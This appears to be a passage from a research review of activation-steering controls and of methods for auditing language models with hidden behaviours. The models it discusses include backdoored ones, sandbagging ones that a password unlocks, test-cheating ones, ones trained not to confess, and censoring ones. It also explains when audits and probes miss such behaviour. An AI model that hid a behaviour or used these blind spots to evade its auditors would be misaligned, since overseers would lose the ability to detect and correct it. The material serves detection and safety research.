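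Luo and colleagues derive a number, A, that predicts how large this problem is. Let dᵢ be the difference for pair i, u the original direction with length 1, and εᵢ the coin toss, which is 1 or −1. With n pairs,

flipped-label vector = (ε₁d₁ + ε₂d₂ + … + εₙdₙ) / n

Its component along u is the average of εᵢ(dᵢ · u). The tosses make this zero on average, but its typical size is rms(dᵢ · u)/√n, where rms stands for root mean square. By the same reasoning, the whole vector has a typical length of rms(length of dᵢ)/√n. The cosine is the component divided by the length, so √n cancels and the cosines have a standard deviation of about

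A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(length of dᵢ)

In the two-pair example, A is 1/√2, or 0.71, which equals the standard deviation exactly. For the anti-sycophancy vector, A is 0.61 and the measured standard deviation was 0.58, compared with 0.014 for random vectors. Collecting more pairs would not help, because the formula no longer depends on n. Across three sets of pairs, with seven layers for each, the standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92, and its correlation with A was 0.98. All of these measurements came from two related Qwen models.

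If the pair differences all have the same length, A is the root mean square of their cosines with the steering vector. This is nearly the same as the directional agreement that Braun found to predict steering success, so the comparison is weakest for the pairs that tend to make the best steering vectors.

The four flipped-label vectors that outperformed the original anti-sycophancy vector had cosines of 0.80–0.93 with it. Because they are so similar to it, their better results are poor evidence that it lacks specificity. A high value of A doesn't invalidate the p-value, which instead depends on the assumption that, without a real link to the behaviour, either text in a pair could equally well have been the target. If that assumption holds, the test will rarely pass a vector by chance, but it may often fail a good one. Luo and colleagues kept their negative verdict and recommend publishing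 A and the cosines beside any such test.

They also compared each vector's effect with its cosine similarity to the original across all 960 vectors. Vectors with a cosine of about 0.30 had 73% of the original's effect, and those with a cosine of about 0.69 had 91%. Even the random family averaged 26.5% of the original's effect. Reversing the original vector changed the score by −3.90, so the direction clearly matters. But many different vectors work nearly as well, so outperforming random vectors can't show that this vector is the correct one. The three families differ in more than their cosines, and the data come from one behaviour at one layer, so the exact percentages may not hold in other settings.

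### When scrambled labels expose a weak result

Relabelling can still catch errors that random vectors miss. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, studied whether a model's explanation of an answer draws on what caused the answer. Each multiple-choice question began with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This made three models 64–68 percentage points more likely to choose that option, but their explanations rarely mentioned the expert.

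Eftekharizadeh looked for directions that represent which option the expert had named, and changed the activations along them while the model generated its explanation. In the model with the largest effect, the direction had a clearly larger effect than random directions matched to the geometry of the activations. But directions fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61–76% of that effect, so only the remaining 24–39% could depend on what the labels meant. Given the *SteerCheck* result, it would be worth checking whether the scrambled-label directions resembled the original, since some of their effect could come from that resemblance. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the causal link is "not established".

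### The tail test and the positive controls

Luo and colleagues also required that steering's worst effects not be much worse than those of the comparison vectors. To check this, they used the seventh-smallest of the 128 effects, roughly the fifth percentile. It was −1.50, so steering made the model considerably more sycophantic on at least seven items, and the vector failed against all three families. They never measured how often a good vector would pass this test, so the failure is weak evidence against this vector.

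A negative result means little if no vector can pass the tests, so they ran the full procedure on two other behaviours, continuing English text in French and avoiding toxic language. The French vector passed every test in both Qwen3 14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The toxicity vector passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. A small departure from the assumption about how pairs got their labels could overturn each of these three passes.

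These controls also flipped labels differently, swapping them for exactly eight pairs in every block of 16. This cancels whatever all the pairs share. In the two-pair example, it leaves only the outcomes with a cosine of 0. The comparison vectors therefore probably resembled the original less and were easier to beat, so the French result does not show that a vector could pass the version of the test that the anti-sycophancy vector failed. Testing the anti-sycophancy vector against balanced flips would be useful.

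### Correcting the user or contradicting them

A vector that makes a model contradict everyone would reduce sycophancy more than random vectors do. To check for this, Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one from a user who is right about the fact and one from a user who is wrong. They tested two models, each with two ways of scoring answers. In all four combinations, steering raised the correct answer's score when the user was wrong. In three of them, it also lowered that score when the user was right, which looks more like opposing the user than correcting errors.

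This could come from the construction pairs, in which the preferred reply always began with "No" and the other with "Yes". Randomly swapping the labels on the two replies cannot separate truthfulness from a preference for "No".

Human raters also judged freely written replies. In DeepSeek, steering raised the share that stated the correct fact by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong, without lowering it when the user was right. In Qwen, steering barely changed the share in either case. These ratings favour DeepSeek, but the only case that had passed both halves of the scoring test was in Qwen.

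### When success and failure are two labels

The same problem arises when researchers try to repair a model by subtracting its activations on failures from its activations on successes. In the earlier task of deciding whether one statement follows from another (entailment) or contradicts it, Llama 3.2 1B calls almost everything an entailment. Nearly all of its errors are therefore on contradictions, and the resulting vector can be a direction for saying "contradiction".

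Researchers built one such vector that corrected the model's answers on all of the contradictions. Random and perpendicular vectors of the same length left the answers unchanged, so the vector passed the usual control. The researchers then tried it on kinds of problem that the model already solved. On 500 entailments, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4% because the steered model called 298 of them contradictions.

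Other tests supported the same conclusion. Steering had its full effect when applied only to the token that states the label, and no effect when applied only to the preceding reasoning. Adding a fixed bonus to the label's score, without changing the activations, gave the same accuracy. A vector from shuffled success and failure labels also flipped the answers, which would be expected if shuffling leaves much of the label direction in place.

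Like the switch to a principal component described earlier, two other changes to the recipe did not solve the problem:

- **Using only contradictions in both sets.** The successes still ended with the word "contradiction" and the failures with "entailment".
- **Steering at layer 2 instead of layer 13.** This raised overall accuracy only from 63.4% to 78.9%, and turned 3,465 correct answers into errors.

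It is less clear whether weaker steering would work. The researchers write that no strength fixes the contradictions without harming the entailments, but one of their tables lists perfect accuracy at several strengths below the one they chose. The remedy mentioned earlier, balancing successes and failures within each label, requires contradictions that the model gets right, but this model gets almost none right without steering.

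### Following the letter instead of the meaning

Changing how a model must express its answer can separate a label from its meaning. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) computed vectors from questions about whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in some situation, with A always meaning taboo, B normal and C expected. They then reassigned the letters and applied the same vectors to new questions in four models.

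With the original letters, steering shifted the models' preference toward the target by 4.63 on a log-probability scale. After each of the five possible reassignments of the letters, steering still shifted preference toward the old letter by 3.00–4.13, while the shift toward the intended meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. These figures already subtract the effect of random vectors of equal length, so a comparison with random vectors alone would not have revealed this dependence on the old letter.

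The directions that most affect the choice of letter accounted for 15.4% of the vectors' squared length but 96.3% of their effect on letter choice. Removing these directions did not make the vectors track meaning any better, so what remained was not a clean concept vector. Taking the activations before the answer options appeared, instead of just before the answer, cut the effect on letter choice by 98%.

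Some vectors followed the meaning more than the letter. In Qwen2.5 7B, this happened when the researchers also varied the set of symbols and the order of the options. It also happened, on average over the models, with vectors from a second dataset on social norms. But the social norms vectors came mostly from middle layers, and in the first dataset the letter had a stronger effect than the meaning only in later layers. The layer may therefore explain part of the difference between the datasets.

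A steering vector can also affect multiple-choice and open-ended answers differently. Gao and colleagues re-tested published vectors for Llama 2 and found that the refusal vector strongly shifted multiple-choice answers towards refusal but did not increase refusals in open-ended answers. The sycophancy vector increased sycophancy in open-ended answers but not in the multiple-choice test.

A vector can even favour whichever answer the model already gives the higher probability. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* describes a fixed vector in Gemma 3 4B that was built to favour correct answers. It favoured the correct answer only on questions where the model already gave that answer the higher probability, and favoured the wrong answer on the rest. An auditor who steers toward "truth" should therefore test separately on questions that the unsteered model gets wrong.

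## Audits of models with hidden behaviours

An auditor who suspects a model of lying or flattery can collect examples of that behaviour and compare them with a reference set. An auditor with no specific suspicion doesn't know what to collect. Methods for this case treat the whole model as the target and compare it with a model believed to be benign, a corpus of ordinary text, or both. Researchers test these methods on model organisms, which are models trained to have an unusual behaviour, so they can check the auditor's answer.

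### The Activation Difference Lens

When a developer has finetuned a model (trained it further on new data), the version from before the finetuning is a natural reference. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compare the two versions with a method they call the Activation Difference Lens. It has four steps:

1. Run both versions on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and record the middle-layer activations for the first five tokens of each.
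2. Subtract the original model's activations from the finetuned model's, and average the differences over all the samples. This gives one vector for each of the five positions.
3. Decode each vector into words. One technique, Patchscope, inserts the vector at the end of a prompt whose pattern is to repeat each word, so the model's next word indicates what the vector represents.
4. Add each vector to the finetuned model's activations while it answers 20 everyday requests, as strongly as possible without making the answers incoherent.

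Both versions read the same text, so the remaining difference is the average effect of the finetuning on unrelated text. One of the test models had developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. Its decoded words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included "a cozy cat coffee".

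To measure how useful this information is, Minder and colleagues gave it to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send a few prompts to both versions. The agent then described what the finetuning was about, and a second model graded the description from 1 to 5. Of the 33 model organisms, 20 had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give bad advice, six played a game in which they hid a word, and one was the cat lover. Agents without the Lens received unsteered answers to the same 20 requests.

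| Agent | Grade of at least 2 (broad objective) | Grade of at least 4 (specific details) |
|---|---|---|
| With the Lens, up to 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| With the Lens, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Without the Lens, up to 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

This is a large advantage, but a grade of 2 requires little. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the agent only has to identify baking as the topic, and may still not know which facts are false. For the models trained on bad advice, the Lens alone revealed bad training data or odd behaviour in three of six cases.

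The researchers also tested ten of the false-fact models using the version from before chat training as the reference. The difference then included chat training as well as the false facts. The agent did about as well as before, so the narrow finetuning had left a clear trace even on top of a much broader change.

### Why the trace may be an artefact

Minder and colleagues see this as a reason for caution. The baking documents all share one subject, so a model can predict them better by representing baking all the time, even on unrelated text. This would be a form of overfitting.

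They tested the idea in three small models by replacing the part of the finetuned activation that lay along the difference vector with the original model's value. Predictions on the finetuning documents got worse in all three. Predictions on ordinary text improved in Qwen and Llama, as expected if the models had overfit, but not in Gemma, where control replacements also did some damage. The controls used differences between the model's activations at two random tokens, a stricter comparison than random vectors, which had even smaller effects.

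If the trace comes from overfitting to one subject, adding other subjects to the training data should weaken it. The researchers mixed ordinary pretraining text into a fixed set of 40,000 finetuning documents. Adding one ordinary text for every ten documents reduced the trace considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. The mixing also made Llama learn the false facts less well, so part of the reduction may reflect weaker learning, but this effect on learning was much smaller in Qwen and Gemma. Ordinary chat training left little or no detectable trace. A success rate of 91% on narrow model organisms therefore probably overstates how well the Lens would work on a commercial model, whose training data cover many subjects.

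A second limit seems to follow from the additive model, because a change that affects few texts adds little to an average. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, so random web text rarely activates it and averaging almost entirely removes it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the original tests of the Lens covered narrow finetunes but no backdoors.

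When ordinary text is mixed into the finetuning data, the model can still contain evidence of the finetuning that the average activation difference no longer shows clearly. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the two versions' outputs instead of their activations. At each position in a reference corpus, it finds the words whose scores as the next word rose most after finetuning, then counts how often each word appears among them. This method beat the Lens at every mixture tested, up to two parts of pretraining text to one of finetuning data, both in the share of relevant words and in the agent's grades.

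A corpus of general web text was enough for most of the models Kocher and colleagues tested, but a multilingual corpus revealed more when a behaviour depended on the language of the request. In a single pass on a model with many implanted biases, they found words related to about a third of the biases.

Comparing two versions of a model can also pick up the format of the finetuning data. In a model trained on false facts about baking and code comments, one of the word clusters that Kocher and colleagues extracted consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic documents. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a related problem with a method that turns activation differences into sentences. The method did worse than the Lens on models trained to give bad advice, possibly because its descriptions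 emphasised the format of the training data over the subject.

### Activation-matched finetuning

To find a behaviour that ordinary text rarely triggers, an auditor can score prompts one at a time instead of averaging over them. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), do this with both a clean model and a benign corpus. They call the model under audit the suspect:

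1. Run the suspect on about 10,000 user prompts from WildChat and record its activations at the last token of each prompt.
2. Finetune a clean public model, usually a close relative of the suspect, until its activations on those prompts match the suspect's as closely as possible.
3. Run both models on new prompts and measure the mismatch that remains.

One of their two measures of the mismatch is

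score = sum over layers of (1 − cosine similarity between the two models' activations)

Matching removes many of the harmless differences between the models. But if the 10,000 prompts never trigger the hidden behaviour, the clean model cannot learn it from them, so the mismatch should be largest on prompts that do trigger it.

The method needs no examples of the behaviour, but the new prompts must include some that come near the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them to cover everyday requests, along with a few groups that the researchers had chosen for being close to a trigger. They ranked the groups by mismatch and scored the ranking on a scale where 1 means that all the relevant groups came first. They also calculated how many standard deviations separated prompts that trigger the behaviour from benign prompts.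 These are the results for the cosine measure:

| Suspects | Ranking score | Ranking score for random order | Standard deviations above benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models with backdoors | 0.40–0.85 | 0.17–0.31 | 7–205 |
| Gemma 2, trained to underperform on tests | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26.3 |
| OLMo, trained to cheat on coding tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 | 22.5 |
| Qwen2.5, possible political censorship | 0.30 | 0.16 | 5.0 |
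| DeepSeek, possible political censorship | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.9 |

An auditor would not normally have the triggering prompts, so the ranking matters more in practice than the last column. One backdoored model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.06 standard deviations above the average, even though they did not trigger the behaviour. This would be a strong clue for an auditor who knew nothing about the trigger. Prompts expressing an obsession with some other fictional series scored 2.74. That is less convincing, because one or two of 518 groups would score that high by chance if the scores were normally distributed.

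Some triggers have no such neighbours. In two of the models, an arbitrary string of characters unlocked harmful answers, and the method cannot be expected to find such a string from ordinary prompts. It did give high scores to groups of harmful requests, which could alert an auditor to a change in how the model refuses. However, the suspect model in this test was not derived from the clean one, and two models with separate safety training will handle such requests somewhat differently even without a hidden behaviour.

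The perfect score for OLMo is also weaker evidence than it looks. It depends on a single relevant group, about automated grading, and nearly all of that model's extra training was on graded tasks. That training could explain the mismatch whether or not the model had learned to cheat. All of the suspect models had 7–9 billion parameters, so it isn't clear how well the method works on much larger ones.

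### When the reference has the behaviour too

Activation-matched finetuning relies on two references, a benign corpus and a clean model, and either can contain the behaviour. If the behaviour appears on common prompts, the benign corpus will include examples of it. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that the clean model then learns to imitate the behaviour and the mismatch disappears. An audit could therefore miss the behaviour in a model that flatters every user.

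The clean model may also have the behaviour from the start. Take political censorship and suppose that the benign prompts never touch on the censored topics, so matching doesn't change how the clean model handles them. There are four possibilities:

| Does the suspect censor? | Does the reference censor? | Mismatch on censored topics | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | High | Censorship found |
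| Yes | Yes | Low | Censorship missed |
| No | Yes | High | False alarm |
| No | No | Low | Correctly cleared |

This is the same cancelling of shared behaviour as in a difference of means, with a whole model as the reference set.

In the Qwen test, Haselhorst and colleagues compared a base model with the version produced by post-training, the later stage that turns it into an assistant. Politically sensitive prompts about China stood out as a group, but they did not in the same comparison for Llama 2. Qwen's post-training therefore changed how the model processes these topics. The researchers stress that this cannot show whether anyone intended the change.

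The test also can't detect censorship that Qwen learned before post-training. If the original training text already left out certain views, both versions learned from it and the comparison cancels out the effect. A weak signal like DeepSeek's is therefore hard to interpret, because post-training may have added little censorship or the reference may already have had most of it.

Using several references helps only partly. An auditor who counts a mismatch only when the suspect model differs from every reference avoids false alarms caused by one odd reference, but misses any behaviour that even one reference shares. Accepting a mismatch with any single reference catches such behaviours but allows those false alarms. Neither rule works if all the references inherited the behaviour from a common ancestor or learned it from the same widely used data. Less closely related models should share fewer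 hidden behaviours, but they also differ in more harmless ways, which makes a hidden behaviour harder to detect.

### Probes in a sandbagging audit

A benign model can also help an auditor interpret a probe for a specific behaviour. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested this in a game between two teams. One team prepared three benign models and two (Cedar and Oak) that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests. The other team had to tell them apart, and knew that one weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, was benign.

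The auditing team trained a deception probe in each model, using the familiar contrast between instructions to be honest and dishonest. A score of 2 in one model need not mean the same as a score of 2 in another, so the researchers aligned the scores on a control set of ordinary conversations:

aligned score = suspect's score − suspect's median on the control set + benign model's median on the control set

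Suppose a suspect model scores 3 on a test and has a median of 1 on the control set, while a benign model scores 0.5 on the test and has a control median of 0. Subtracting the control medians gives aligned scores of 2 for the suspect and 0.5 for the benign model. But if the suspect is also deceptive in ordinary conversations and its control median is 2.5, its aligned score falls to 0.5 and it looks benign. Taylor and colleagues warn of this problem. The control set should resemble the tests but be free of the target behaviour, and an auditor who doesn't trust the model can't easily find text that meets both conditions.

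The probes worked on Cedar, giving it higher scores than the benign model on many tests. After the game, the researchers confirmed that Cedar's scores fell when a password restored its full performance. The difference remained when they compared only correct answers or only incorrect ones. In tic-tac-toe, however, the probe tended to score Cedar's good moves as more deceptive than its blunders.

The probes failed on Oak, whose scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when the password restored its performance. The auditing team had suspected a problem because, when it told each model to underperform as a check, Oak's performance fell but its probe scores did not rise. Harmless quirks in the models' writing also set off the probes, and the team found no clean way to correct for them.

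The control set also made the team more suspicious of Maple, a benign model. During the game, the control set was a small collection of simple exchanges, such as a question about the capital of France, and Maple had high scores at the final layer compared with it. The effect disappeared when the researchers later used Alpaca, a larger and more varied set of conversations.

The team did not trust the probes enough to act on them. At the end of the first phase, it estimated a 25% chance that Cedar was sandbagging and had classified only one of the five models correctly. In the second phase, the team was allowed to train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct solution improved its test performance so much that the team raised its estimate to 96%.

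After the game, the researchers tried probes aimed specifically at sandbagging. They had the benign Llama model answer school mathematics problems under a helpful prompt and under a prompt to underperform. The prompts were equally long so that a probe could not use a token's position as a clue. The researchers kept only the problems that the model answered correctly under the first prompt and incorrectly under the second. This filter was meant to ensure that the model was underperforming in one set and not in the other. But it also means that every sandbagging example has a wrong answer and every benign example has a right one, so a probe could succeed in training by detecting errors.

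These probes were about as useful as the first ones. Cedar scored above the benign model on hacking challenges and tic-tac-toe, but not on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems on which Cedar was also sandbagging. Oak consistently scored below the benign model, and the password made no difference to its scores.

### Comparing responses with sparse autoencoder latents

An auditor can also look for unknown behaviours in what models write, without access to their activations. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, have a separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, read the responses of every model under study. They record which of its sparse autoencoder latents become active in each response. Most of these latents have a short description, such as "mentions of dogs", so together they label each text with thousands of properties at once. To find what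 is distinctive about one dataset, they calculate for each latent

difference = share of target texts where it is active − highest share in any other dataset

Subtracting the highest rate among the other models is quite different from subtracting a grand mean. Suppose a latent for flattery is active in 60% of the target model's responses, 55% of one other model's, and 5% of each of the remaining eight models'. Subtracting the average of the nine other models would leave 49 percentage points, while subtracting the highest leaves only 5. The method therefore finds what is unique to the target. An auditor looking for flattery would miss it if even one other model flattered users as often, so a single contaminated reference matters more here than in an average.

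The researchers tested the method on two collections with known differences: film descriptions from different genres, and answers one model wrote in different tones. GPT-5 compared the top five latents with the true difference, giving 1 for a match, 0.5 for a related property and 0 for an unrelated one. The average scores were 0.75 for films and 0.80 for tones. Some latents were only indirect clues, such as a top latent for an "organized" tone that was about transitions between questions and answers in educational text.

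They then compared models on identical prompts, so the topics matched. Grok-4 clarified ambiguities in a request 20 percentage points more often than nine other leading models. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed structured thinking in its answers to coding problems 19 points more often when a system prompt told it that it was being evaluated than when it had no system prompt. Having any system prompt might have contributed to that change. Comparing the evaluation prompt with a prompt about deployment would show how much of the change was due to the mention of evaluation.

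Asking language models to find the differences cost 2–8 times as much as using the latents, and it found smaller differences on average. The latents are especially cheap for comparing many models, because the reader model processes each response only once.

The method can find only properties that have a latent with a usable description. The autoencoder has 65,536 latents, but Jiang and colleagues found descriptions for only 61,521. They think this may be because the company that trained the autoencoder removed many features related to harmful content. Those features could be some of the most important ones for an auditor. The method also misses any behaviour that none of the prompts trigger, because that behaviour will not appear in the responses.

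### AuditBench

These methods come from separate studies with different models and measures of success, which makes them hard to compare. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 sets of auditing tools on the same 56 models. Each model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from synthetic documents that describe it, and half from conversations that demonstrate it. The researchers also trained all the models not to confess, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest.

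The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits.

The best tools also used only text. They had a second model write many varied inputs for the audited model to continue, such as the opening of a document or of a reply. These three tools raised the success rate to 51.6–58.0%. Without the second model, the same sampling techniques did no better than chat, partly because the agent seldom used them well. In two-thirds of the audits that offered the document-continuation tool, the agent never tried it.

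Five tools used the model's activations. Two were steering vectors, and the other three decoded activations into words, latents or short descriptions. Whether they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the models:

| Source of the behaviour | Training not to confess | Average effect of the five activation tools on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
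| Conversations | Weaker | Little change |
| Synthetic documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

The tools helped only with the kind of model that was also easiest to audit by other means. This is consistent with Minder and colleagues' warning about models trained on synthetic documents. In addition, only half of the second group's training data consisted of conversations demonstrating the behaviour, and the rest was ordinary. This resembles the mixing that weakened the Lens, although the two groups differ in other ways.

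Sheshadri and colleagues give an overall success rate for the agent in 13 conditions. The worst condition steered the audited model with the difference in activations between honest and dishonest responses. This was meant to make the model more candid, but it cut the agent's success rate to 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to misbehaviour they did not have, and the agent spent its time following these false leads. A vector that makes a model confess more does not necessarily make it more honest, and testing the vector on models with nothing to confess would help to distinguish the two effects.

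Other activation tools produced accurate clues that the agent failed to use. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder tool correctly pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. But the same tool helped the agent detect a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 audits of one model, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone. Two of the text-only tools did better, with 15 of 16. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help to use such tools.

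None of the five activation tools in AuditBench compared the audited model with the original Llama. AuditBench shows that several ways of examining a single model's activations add little to good prompting, but it did not test the Activation Difference Lens or activation-matched finetuning. It would be useful to repeat the experiment with the same agent and give it access to the original model, especially for the models that learned from conversations.
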